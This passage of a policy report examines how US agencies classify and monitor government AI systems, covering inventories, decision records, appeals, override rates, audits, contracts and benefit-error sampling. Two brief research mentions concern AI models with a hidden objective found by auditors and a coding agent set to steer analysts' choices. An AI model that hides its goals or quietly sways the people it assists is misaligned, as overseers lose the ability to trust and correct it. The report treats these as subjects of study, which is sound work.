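The five departments without updates matter more because they include the main immigration and law enforcement agencies. In January, Homeland Security's inventory listed Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs immigration agents take. FedScoop reported that agents were already using it while Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was still working on the impact assessment. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* also described unfinished assessments at the Justice Department.

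Two government shutdowns had probably slowed Homeland Security down. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

The Internal Revenue Service was also late. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) describes an inspector general's review of five of the agency's AI uses. Staff said they had checked the data for all five, but four had no testing documents. The agency promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

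### New labels and long pilots

Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had over 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had filled in most of the missing safeguards. It also reclassified a Transportation Security Administration screening tool as high-impact, but other changes made its systems harder to follow.

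Customs and Border Protection reclassified its mobile identity tool for travellers as not high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously described. The department did explain a similar reclassification of a visa database, which it called an advanced search function. An outsider can at least dispute that explanation by finding out what officers do with the search results.

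ICE moved its licence-plate tracking tool, which had been operational since September 2025, back to pilot status and erased its safeguard entries, all of which had been marked "in-progress". A pilot can legitimately follow a failed launch, for instance if the agency withdraws a tool from most offices and tests it in one. ICE gave no such explanation, and changing the label alone would not reduce the number of drivers it tracks. The inventory would be more useful if every pilot had an end date and a maximum number of people.

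The updated list also showed that ICE had been using a translation tool in immigration work since June 2025, although the January version had listed the tool as pre-deployment. ICE retired another high-impact tool, the "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond.

Health and Human Services is the clearest case of a department interpreting "high-impact" narrowly. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* found only two high-impact entries among nearly 450, both still in pre-deployment. The share was 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs. The department's 2024 inventory included a tool to read reports about the safety of children released from its care and recommend which to handle first. The 2025 inventory lists a very similar tool under another name and doesn't mention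 prioritising. The department decided that this tool was not high-impact because it only extracts data and checks that forms are complete.

If staff still decide the order themselves, that may be correct. But even a tool that recommends nothing could delay help for a child if it misses a sentence about abuse. The test of changing only the output would cover such a tool, while the principal-basis test might not.

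Agencies across the government initially presumed that 110 of their AI uses were high-impact, then decided they were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many of them argued that the system was not a principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether a system is part of the decision-making process at all.

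Waivers have been rarer. The Department of Energy reported one, for a document search tool it had not classed as high-impact. Waivers could become more common at Homeland Security, where a directive that took effect in September lets the chief AI officer waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its prohibitions (FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026)). A waiver must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to the seven practices, but it is unclear whether they apply to the department's own ban on improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected that the officer could lift such a ban without independent review, public notice or an expiry date.

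### The agencies' case for a narrow scope

Each high-impact label creates work. Veterans Affairs has 90 deployed high-impact uses, so it must carry out and document 630 separate practices. If the label covered every tool that plays any part in a decision, staff might spend their time on paperwork for harmless systems and have less left for dangerous ones. OMB tells agencies to keep precautions proportionate to the risk.

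FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, argued in August 2026 that most AI used to write job announcements, evaluate applicants or review files before an offer is not high-impact. The office reasoned that when an official independently reviews the data, examines the logic and adopts the result, the justification for the decision comes from that official. Its chief information officer, Adam Starr, said some agencies had been "overly cautious" and that using AI alongside human judgement led to better outcomes.

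Officials who review each case independently should catch many of the software's errors, but whether their review is independent depends on their workload. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an Agriculture Department IT official who thought such review was unsustainable after cuts. In Michigan, thousands of the fraud findings that the agency later reversed had gone to an investigator.

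An agency that relies on human review to avoid the high-impact label no longer has to monitor the system, so it loses the main way of finding out whether its reviewers approve nearly everything. It would make more sense to require monitoring first and relax the requirement once the agency has shown that its staff disagree with the software when they should. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer guidance but worried that a tool could summarise and recommend candidates without any of the minimum safeguards. The Office of Personnel Management reminded agencies that the high-impact label does not prohibit the use of a tool.

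### Systems that never reach the list

An impact test cannot help with a system that nobody has listed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review for Congress of twenty agencies' AI inventories, found incomplete or inaccurate data in fifteen. Two agencies had listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

The lists have since grown. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counted 3,611 uses for 2025, 1,818 of them deployed or piloted. It calculated a one-year rise of 105%, while FedScoop, evidently using a higher total for 2024, calculated nearly 70%. GovExec (2026) reported that 445 of the uses were high-impact. Much of the growth came from NASA, which went from 18 entries to 425 mainly because it began reporting research projects, so the totals are a poor guide to how much AI the government uses.

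An agency can leave an AI system out of its inventory, as the Small Business Administration did. The agency published no inventory from 2021 through 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026), and its first, in March 2026, had seven entries. It had meanwhile signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general found the pilot missing from the inventory and believed it was high-impact. Managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent and OMB presumes that fraud detection is high-impact. Contract records mentioned the project, so a journalist could have found it before the inspector general reported.

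Agencies may lawfully omit some systems. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) found that 65 of the IRS's 126 active AI uses were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research. Publishing exactly how an audit model selects returns could help people evade tax. An agency could still publish the number of withheld systems and name the official responsible for them.

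Even a complete inventory entry may be of limited use. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that in February 2026 GAO found the required information in Homeland Security's inventory, but the entries gave little detail about how well immigration enforcement tools performed. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, judged that the department failed to meet even the current administration's minimal standards. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* adds that some entries lack a permanent identifier. Without one, an outsider cannot easily tell whether an agency has retired a tool or renamed it.

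### Rules in the EU, Canada, the UK and New York City

Other governments draw the boundary differently, and only some of them require monitoring.

| Rule | Does it cover systems that only follow written rules? | Must the agency monitor after launch? | A likely way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No | Yes, if high-impact | Deny that the output is a principal basis |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, if high-risk, but not until December 2027 at the earliest | Describe the task as merely preparatory |
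| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Yes | Yes, on a schedule | Keep the system in testing |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Sometimes | No | Deny that the tool has a significant influence |
| New York City's Local Law 35 | Generally not | No | Treat the tool as a basic computer process |

The EU AI Act divides the monitoring of high-risk systems, such as software that decides eligibility for public benefits, between the supplier and the agency using the system (the "deployer"). The supplier must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. The agency must monitor the system according to the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. If the agency has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and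 tell the supplier and the regulator.

A listed system can still avoid the high-risk label if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. However, the Act treats any listed system that profiles individuals as high-risk, so a fraud score would be hard to exempt. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems such as benefits software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

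Canada's directive comes closest to the impact test suggested here. It covers technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgement, and it expressly includes rules-based systems, so it would have covered a system like Robodebt. Before launch, a federal department answers a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and publishes the result. The department must then monitor outcomes on a schedule. However, the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and the directive does not apply to systems in test environments.

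The UK standard requires central government departments to publish descriptions of tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly, and to say who is responsible for them. This requirement is government policy, not statute. HMRC's travel-data match seems to qualify, but a published description alone would not have shown HMRC that it was stopping payments to eligible families.

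New York City's law sets a fairly broad test for how much a tool must influence decisions to be covered. *New York City Council No. 1806-A*, as recorded in AGORA, covers tools that "make or assist in making decisions" with a material effect on the public's rights, benefits or safety. The tools must derive from machine learning, predictive analytics or similar data analysis, and the law excludes basic processes such as spreadsheets. Each year agencies must report each tool's purpose, data, supplier and start date, and how they use its results.

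According to NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), 19 of the 58 city agencies that took part for 2025 reported a total of 86 tools, up from 55 the year before. The other 39, including the housing authority and the probation department, reported none. They may have had no tools to report, but the published figures do not show how thoroughly they checked.

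The entries from New York's child welfare agency show what a good list can reveal. One of the agency's models ranks open investigations by the likelihood of severe harm to a child, and a quality team uses the ranking to choose about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 cases a year for extra review. The agency reported this model, although a federal agency might argue that such a model decides nothing about any family. It also disclosed that it had retrained the model, partly because changes in policy and practice had caused drift. The law did not require the agency to check for drift or to report how often the model had missed a child in danger.

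## Recording use, outcomes, overrides and appeals

To report how often its system is wrong, an agency needs a record of each decision and of what happened to the claimant afterwards. It has to keep these records from the first day, because staff cannot easily work out later what an old version of the software did with data that has since changed.

### What to keep for each decision

| Field | What the agency stores | What an analyst can do with it |
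|---|---|---|
| Claim number | One number that every connected system uses | Follow a claim from the form to the appeal |
| System version | The version of the software, rules or model, and its settings | Find everyone affected by a faulty update |
| Inputs | The data as the system received it, with its source and date | Tell a wrong record from a wrong rule |
| Output | The score, flag or recommendation, including "no flag" | Look for cases the system missed |
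| Official's view | What the official could see, and for how long the file was open | Judge whether a real check was possible |
| Official's action and reason | Whether the official accepted or changed the output, and on what evidence | Calculate and explain the override rate |
| Final decision | The result, the date and the letter sent | Compare the output with what happened |
| Appeal and result | The date, the outcome and the ground for any reversal | Separate agency mistakes from new evidence |

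The agency should store the inputs themselves, even though they already sit in another database. If it keeps only a link and the record is later corrected, an analyst who opens the claim a year later will see the corrected version and may not understand why the software denied it. Stored inputs would also have given HMRC a chance to notice that it had accidentally switched from one year of travel records to five, because some of the absences would have had older dates. If a language model summarises medical letters, the agency must keep each summary too, as a second run may produce a different one.

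The reason field is the easiest to fill in badly, because an official can write "evidence reviewed" on every file. Even a fluent explanation may be worth little. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) evaluated an AI agent that could depart from a fraud classifier's result and explain why. The agent's coherent explanations led to misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgement. Whether a caseworker or an AI agent gives the reason, it should name the document or fact that settled the matter, so that somebody else can look it up.

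### Measuring a baseline before launch

A baseline is the same set of measurements taken while officials still decide without the system. Without one, the invented agency can't tell whether its 5% wrongful denial rate is better or worse than before. If 8% of the caseworkers' own denials were wrong, the software is an improvement, but if only 3% were, it adds 400 wrong denials a month.

To get the baseline, the agency can recheck a random sample of old decisions, using the same method and covering the same season as its checks after launch. This is difficult to do later, once the old process is gone and officials are used to the software. Shaefer and Gray needed federal returns going back many years to show that Michigan's fraud findings had jumped.

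The agency also has to fix its definitions in advance, since people often quote a percentage without saying what it is a percentage of.

| Indicator | Fraction | Invented agency, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Denial rate | Denials ÷ claims decided | 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20% |
| Wrongful denial rate | Denials that a correct application of the rules would have granted ÷ denials | 1,000 ÷ 20,000 = 5% |
| Appeal rate | Denials appealed ÷ denials | 1,600 ÷ 20,000 = 8% |
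| Reversal rate | Appealed decisions overturned ÷ appealed decisions | 640 ÷ 1,600 = 40% |
| Reversals as a share of denials | Appealed decisions overturned ÷ denials | 640 ÷ 20,000 = 3.2% |
| Override rate | Outputs that officials change ÷ outputs | 5,400 ÷ 10,800 fraud flags = 50% |
| Disparity ratio | One group's rate ÷ another group's rate | 8% ÷ 4% = 2 |

Appeals arrive weeks or months after the denial, so the agency should count each one under the month of the denial. If it divided the appeals received in June by the denials made in June, a sudden doubling of denials would halve the apparent appeal rate just when the system might be going wrong.

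### Why appeals mislead in both directions

Checking a random sample shows that 5% of the invented agency's denials are wrong. Its appeals data for one month include two figures that could be mistaken for this error rate. The agency reversed 40% of the denials that people appealed, which is eight times the error rate, and 3.2% of all denials, which is below it.

Even if all 640 reversals corrected real mistakes, 360 of the 1,000 wrongly denied people would still be without their benefit. The true number is probably higher, since some appeals succeed because the claimant sends a document that the agency had never seen and had no duty to ask for. If 240 of the reversals happened this way, appeals corrected only 400 of the mistakes and left 600. The record therefore needs to include the reason for each reversal.

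Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Suppose the agency rewrites its denial letter and moves the paragraph about appeals to the last page. Appeals fall to 800 and reversals to 320. The reversal rate is still 40%, but reversals have dropped to 1.6% of denials. A manager could present that drop as progress, even though the software is still wrong 1,000 times a month. The agency would also learn nothing about wrongful grants, because people don't appeal decisions to pay them.

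People who do not appeal differ from those who do. Green (2021), a critic of policies that rely on human oversight of government algorithms, notes that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review. In Michigan, many of the accused never saw the notice. Others may be too ill to appeal, assume the computer is right, or simply apply again. An agency can look for this last group in its records by counting the people it denied who made a successful claim within, say, three months. Some of them will have had a change of circumstances, so the agency can't treat the count as an error rate, but it can use it to decide when to review files.

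Feedback forms have a similar weakness. A participant in a NIST workshop, quoted by Rao and colleagues, expected people to ignore automatic surveys unless they were unhappy. Other people may not know they can report a problem, or may find reporting too much trouble.

### What an override rate can show

In the earlier example of the invented agency, only 900 of the 10,800 fraud flags are correct, so careful investigators would override 9,900 of them, or 92%. An override rate of 50% may seem high, but it would mean that investigators upheld 5,400 flags, at least 4,500 of them against honest people.

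The override rate also combines good overrides with bad ones. Suppose two officials each review 1,000 proposed denials, 50 of them wrong. The first changes exactly those 50. The second also changes 50, but only five of those were wrong. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the first leaves no mistakes, while the second leaves 45 wrong denials and creates 45 wrong grants. That is 90 mistakes, compared with the 50 the software would have made alone. To tell the two officials apart, a supervisor needs the right answer for at least a sample of files, and should then report the share of wrong outputs that officials corrected and the share of correct outputs that they wrongly changed.

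The override rate limits how many errors officials could have corrected, even when the right answers for individual files are unknown. If 5% of outputs are wrong and officials change 1% of outputs, they have corrected at most a fifth of the errors. A sudden fall in the override rate, or a large difference between two offices handling similar claims, is also worth investigating.

An overall override rate can hide whom the overrides help. Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score before deciding whether to release defendants before trial. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) describes a 2018 study by Stevenson, which found that judges tended to accept low scores for white defendants and override similar scores for black defendants. Releases rose at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years, a decline that a review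 in the first few months would have missed.

### Do officials defer to algorithms?

Governments still depend on human review. GAO has told US agencies that they need a human in the loop when they use AI against fraud. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, says this is fast becoming the default safeguard in American policy.

Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. They often fail to spot bad outputs, and their overrides often make decisions worse. The policies therefore give false reassurance and let suppliers and agencies avoid responsibility by blaming the human overseers. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works. The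 public would then review and approve the plan before adoption.

It matters whether real officials behave like the people in experiments. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked participants in the Netherlands to imagine they were school board members who had to let one of three teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10, supposedly 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the score and others that human consultants had.

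| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Most participants ignored the score wherever it came from, and the civil servants trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants. This counts against the idea that officials automatically defer to computers. But the experiment put the contrary evidence beside the score, whereas a caseworker may have to open several documents to find it. Part of the worry about automation is that people stop looking for such evidence.

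In the second experiment, the researchers also tested whether people follow advice selectively. They gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one. Participants of Dutch descent followed the score 8.6% of the time for the Dutch name and 12.3% for the Moroccan name, with no clear difference between algorithmic and human advice. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference between the names was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers justified by saying they had predicted the direction.

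Civil servants showed the reverse pattern, following the score 8.3% of the time for the Dutch name and 5.0% for the Moroccan name. They took part in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but hard to be sure of without a survey of civil servants from before the scandal, and nobody knows how long such alertness lasts.

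Other experiments have found more deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When an AI system gave wrong advice on easy cases, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with the company's coding agent. The researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favour one option, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so the result does not mean that the analysts accepted mistakes. It suggests that the software's suggestion may decide a borderline claim, where the rules leave room for judgement, even though a person signs the decision.

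Telling people that a computer produced something can affect how they correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, which was labelled as coming from either a human or AI. PsyPost reports that over 1,300 teachers in Greece took part. The researchers measured a "grading fairness gap" from the teachers' revised marks, and *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) reports that the gap was 22% larger under the AI label. An agency that starts labelling its software's recommendations could therefore change its override rate without changing the software, which is one reason to record what the official saw.

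The choice of participants seems to explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of excessive deference and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and were probably in a hurry. Studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence or none. This is the best reason to doubt that Green's conclusion applies to every agency, although a caseworker with too many files may be more like a hurried online worker than like one of these experts.

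Ugale (2026) argues in *Bias in the Loop* that fraud examiners rely too heavily on risk scores and gravitate towards familiar patterns. Ugale sees these as predictable effects of working under pressure, and wants pilots and audits to measure how examiners use a tool as well as how accurate it is. Even tests of the tools themselves may be uncommon. In the *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report*, a survey by ACFE, the professional body for fraud examiners, 75% of respondents called bias an important factor in adopting AI, but only 18% said that their organisations test their models for it. The second figure may be low partly because only 25% of organisations use AI or machine learning in their anti-fraud analysis.

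An agency can test its own officials with files whose correct answers it already knows, so it does not have to settle this debate. The officials will still be unable to see some problems, such as the age disparity in the Universal Credit model. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) therefore separate the official who corrects single outputs from the people who study totals over days or weeks and can have the system redesigned. They warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

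### NIST's six categories and the main obstacles

The indicators so far mostly concern whether decisions are right. Rao and colleagues propose a wider list, drawn from 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

| Category | Question | What the invented agency could track |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Wrongful denial rate |
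| Operational | Does it provide a consistent service? | Outages, and claims lost between systems |
| Human factors | Is it clear to people, and are its outputs good? | Override rate, and time spent on each file |
| Security | Can anyone attack or misuse it? | Staff looking up files without a reason |
| Compliance | Does it follow the law and other rules? | Decisions checked against the current statute |
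| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Rent arrears after a wrongful denial |

A system can do well in one category and badly in another: Australia's automatic cancellations worked as intended but were unlawful.

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected a problem that practitioners meet every day. The list shows what experts worry about but not how common each problem is, and its authors mainly had language models and similar systems in mind.

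Several of the reported obstacles would affect a benefits agency. Participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline, and wanted agreed thresholds for triggering a review. Correct answers to compare with the system's outputs are often late, expensive or missing. Logs are scattered across systems, so an analyst may be unable to connect a score with the appeal that followed. Monitoring costs money, especially when people have to check outputs, and agencies struggle to hire staff who know how to do it. One participant complained that getting approval for a field study could take months.

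Participants also mentioned two traps in choosing indicators. One is the streetlight effect, the habit of searching wherever data is easiest to find. An agency might rely on appeals, for example, because it already has the files. The other is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. If managers earn bonuses for a low reversal rate, they can settle strong appeals before a hearing without fixing the software. The agency should therefore count those settlements as reversals, and people whose results depend on the rechecks should not choose which files are rechecked.

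### What auditors could and could not learn in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit by the firm Eticas that shows how much depends on which records an agency kept. The audit examined how Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches jobseekers with employers. When an employer sends a vacancy, an analyst turns it into filters and keywords, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, and picks a shortlist from the results.

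The auditors obtained about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The entries included sex, age, country of origin, education, sector, salary band, contract type and how far the candidate got. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, so the totals looked fair, but the auditors found differences when they broke down the shortlisting figures by type of job.

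| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Disparity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

US employment guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but EU and Spanish law set no such threshold. The audit gives men's overall shortlisting rate as 11.89%, which is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands. The salary comparison therefore seems to leave out many entries, and its results are less reliable than the large sample suggests.

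The data contained no candidates aged 55 and over, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. They may never have registered, analysts or employers may have screened them out, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data. Non-binary candidates reached the shortlist 3.51% of the time, but the size of their disadvantage is uncertain because they had only 285 entries.

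The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also narrowed, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate fell from roughly 18% to 9%, which would have halved the gap even if women's chances relative to men's had stayed the same. The gap shrank by more than half, so women's relative position improved, but the auditors could not determine why.

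Galdón-Clavell could not test several of the most likely explanations for the differences. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but Barcelona Activa kept no record of which filters or keywords its analysts used, which candidates a search left out, or why an analyst rejected someone. The supplier did not disclose how its matching worked or whether it had tested the platform for fairness. The data also lacked candidates' skills and experience, so Galdón-Clavell treats the differences as signs of risk and does not attribute them to the software, the analysts or the applicants. The reassuring hiring figure is also doubtful, because the agency does not systematically find out whom employers hire.

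Barcelona Activa could have stored the search terms and filters at very little cost, and the auditors could then have checked directly whether analysts were excluding women or older people. The agency could not have recorded the supplier's matching logic, because it had no access to it.

### Contract terms that secure the data

An agency has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract, so it should settle its rights to data then. The contract can list the fields in the decision record and require the supplier to deliver them every month, in a format that the agency can read without the supplier's software. A right to request logs is weaker, because the supplier may have deleted them before the agency asks. The agency also needs to keep its copy after the contract ends, since appeals and compensation claims can continue for years.

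The contract needs a separate clause on updates. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners struggle to keep up with rapid releases and to check new features before staff start using them. The supplier could give 30 days' written notice of any change that might affect a decision, so the agency could run the old and new versions on the same past claims. If the two versions give different results for 300 of 10,000 claims, staff can read those claims before deciding whether to accept the update. An urgent security repair cannot wait a month, but the supplier can report it the same day and the agency can run the comparison afterwards.

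The agency should secure audit access for itself and any auditor it appoints, including access to a test copy of the system and the results of the supplier's own evaluations. Access can determine whether an audit succeeds. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to find a hidden objective in an AI model. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without access to it failed.

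Suppliers may object that an audit would expose trade secrets or other customers' information. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and examine only the agency's version. That answers much of the objection, though probably not all of it when many customers share a model. Existing privacy promises can also prevent a supplier from handing over logs, so the contract should state from the start who may see personal data and for what purpose. These terms will raise the price, and a small agency may have little power to insist on them. It could buy jointly with other agencies, or choose simpler software that it can inspect itself.

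### When an agency does not record race or disability

A contract cannot give an agency data that nobody collected. In Barcelona, 24% of records did not include gender and 14.5% did not include country of origin. Many agencies do not ask about race or disability, sometimes to avoid discrimination, but this makes it hard for them to find out whether their system discriminates.

The most direct solution is to ask claimants, on a voluntary form that caseworkers cannot see. Those who decline may differ from those who answer, so the agency should report them as a separate group. Suppose 4,800 of the invented agency's 20,000 denied claimants leave the question blank. If the wrongful denial rate is 5% overall and 4% among those who answered, it is about 8% among those who did not. An analyst who dropped the blank forms would leave out the group with the higher wrongful denial rate.

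An agency can also link its claims to another official source, such as a disability register. This avoids asking claimants again, but a register covers only people whom an authority has already recognised as disabled, and it may be out of date. Agencies can also estimate ethnicity from surnames and neighbourhoods. This is cheap and can cover every claimant, but it misclassifies people who took a surname from another ethnic group when they married, or who live where few of their own group do.

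These mistakes usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose 5,000 of the invented agency's denials go to a minority group and 8% of them are wrong, while 4% of the other 15,000 are wrong, so the true disparity ratio is 2. Suppose also that the estimate puts 80% of each group in the right category, and that its mistakes are unrelated to whether the denial was wrong.

| Estimated group | Denials | Wrong denials | Wrongful denial rate |
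|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 4,000 + 3,000 = 7,000 | 320 + 120 = 440 | 6.3% |
| Others | 1,000 + 12,000 = 13,000 | 80 + 480 = 560 | 4.3% |

The ratio falls from 2 to about 1.5, and an agency with a warning level of 1.6 would not investigate. If the ethnicity estimates are less accurate for the people the software treats badly, the error could be larger, or the ratio could come out too high instead of too low. The agency can correct some of this error by asking a small random sample of claimants about their ethnicity and comparing the answers with the estimates.

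All three methods create sensitive information about benefit claimants. A surname estimate may assign someone an ethnicity they never disclosed and would reject. A leaked disability file could damage people's standing with employers or insurers, and claimants may reasonably fear that another department will use the data for immigration enforcement. The agency can reduce these risks by giving the group data to a separate statistical office, which returns only totals and deletes the individual records on a fixed date. The time and details of an event can identify a person even after names are removed, as Rao and colleagues note about incident reports.

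Testing with invented claims avoids the privacy problem. As in the Dutch experiment, a tester can submit the same case under two surnames, or with and without a disability, and compare the results. If they differ, the system or the official is treating people differently because of their group. But a system can pass this test and still harm one group more than another. For example, software that handles irregular wages badly would treat both versions alike, but would still wrongly deny more people from any group that does more casual work.

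## Testing a sample of decisions and setting alarm levels

Appeals and overrides are only weak evidence of the wrongful denial rate. To estimate it, an agency has to draw denials at random and have someone decide them again. Two large US benefit programmes do this. Other agencies can copy much of their method and learn from how states have made their results look better than they were.

### How SNAP and unemployment insurance re-decide cases

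The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) provides food aid to about 42 million people. States decide the claims, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) supervises a permanent check on their decisions called SNAP Quality Control. The federal regulation *§ 275.11 Sampling*, published in the eCFR, requires each state to draw two random samples a month, one of households it is paying and one of households it has denied, suspended or cut off. USDA generally recommends starting at a random point on the list and taking cases at a fixed interval. To draw 200 of the invented agency's 20,000 denials, a reviewer would pick a random number from 1 to 100, start with that file, and take every hundredth file after it. States may not swap a selected case for another, which stops reviewers from avoiding difficult files.

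To review the case of a household that receives benefits, reviewers interview the household and verify its circumstances from several sources. States review about 50,000 of these cases a year, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. Federal reviewers recheck about half of them, and USDA uses both sets of results to calculate each state's error rate. The check on denials is lighter. Under eCFR's *§ 275.13 Review of negative cases*, the reviewer reads the case file to see whether it supports the reason the state gave, and may contact the household if the file leaves that unclear.

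Unemployment insurance has a similar check, Benefit Accuracy Measurement, which uses small weekly samples. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) requires each state to draw 360 or 480 paid claims a year, depending on the state's size. Each state must also draw 150 denials for earning too little to qualify, 150 over how the job ended, and 150 over other conditions, such as looking for work.

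O'Rourke (2025) explains in *Workers Denied* that investigators use the file on these denials but also conduct new interviews and collect new data. A file with missing wages will seem to justify a denial. In Georgia, incorrect wage records accounted for 98% of the errors in denials for low earnings, so a reviewer who read only the file would probably have missed most of them.

### What the published rates mean

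The figures below come from USDA (2026), USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025), the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity*, and O'Rourke.

| Check | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| SNAP benefits overpaid or underpaid | Fiscal year 2025 | 10.62% of benefits |
| SNAP denials, suspensions and terminations with any error | Fiscal year 2024 | 43.81% of cases |
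| Unemployment benefits overpaid | Year to June 2025 | 12.65% of benefits |
| Unemployment benefits underpaid | Year to June 2025 | 0.50% of benefits |
| Wrongful unemployment denials for low earnings | 2023 | 11.26% of those denials |

The SNAP payment error rate adds underpayments to overpayments. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, gives the example of a state that issues $10 million in benefits. The state pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays others by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. Its error rate is 6%, although its net overspending is 4%.

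The 43.81% figure counts late decisions, unclear letters and missed procedures as well as wrong decisions, so it does not mean that nearly half of SNAP denials were wrong. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* gives a breakdown for 2023, when the overall rate was 44.5% and the decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases. That 17% can include households that were ineligible for another reason. If a state denied a household for missing documents that it had in fact received, the denial would count as an error even if the household earned too much to qualify.

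California's unemployment figures show a similar gap. Investigators found an error in 97% of its denials for low earnings, but judged only 26% of the denials improper. In most of the other cases, the state had mishandled a required check of the worker's more recent wages, but a proper check would not have changed the result. When an agency reports one combined figure, it is hard for outsiders to tell procedural errors, such as a badly worded letter, from errors that wrongly deny people benefits.

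State figures are also imprecise. Georgia's 35% rate of wrongful denials for low earnings is based on 146 cases. In the Labor Department's example report for a fictional state, the rate for such denials is 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 percentage points. Even after a full year, a state with that result could not be confident whether its true rate was 6% or 17%.

### Errors that the checks leave out

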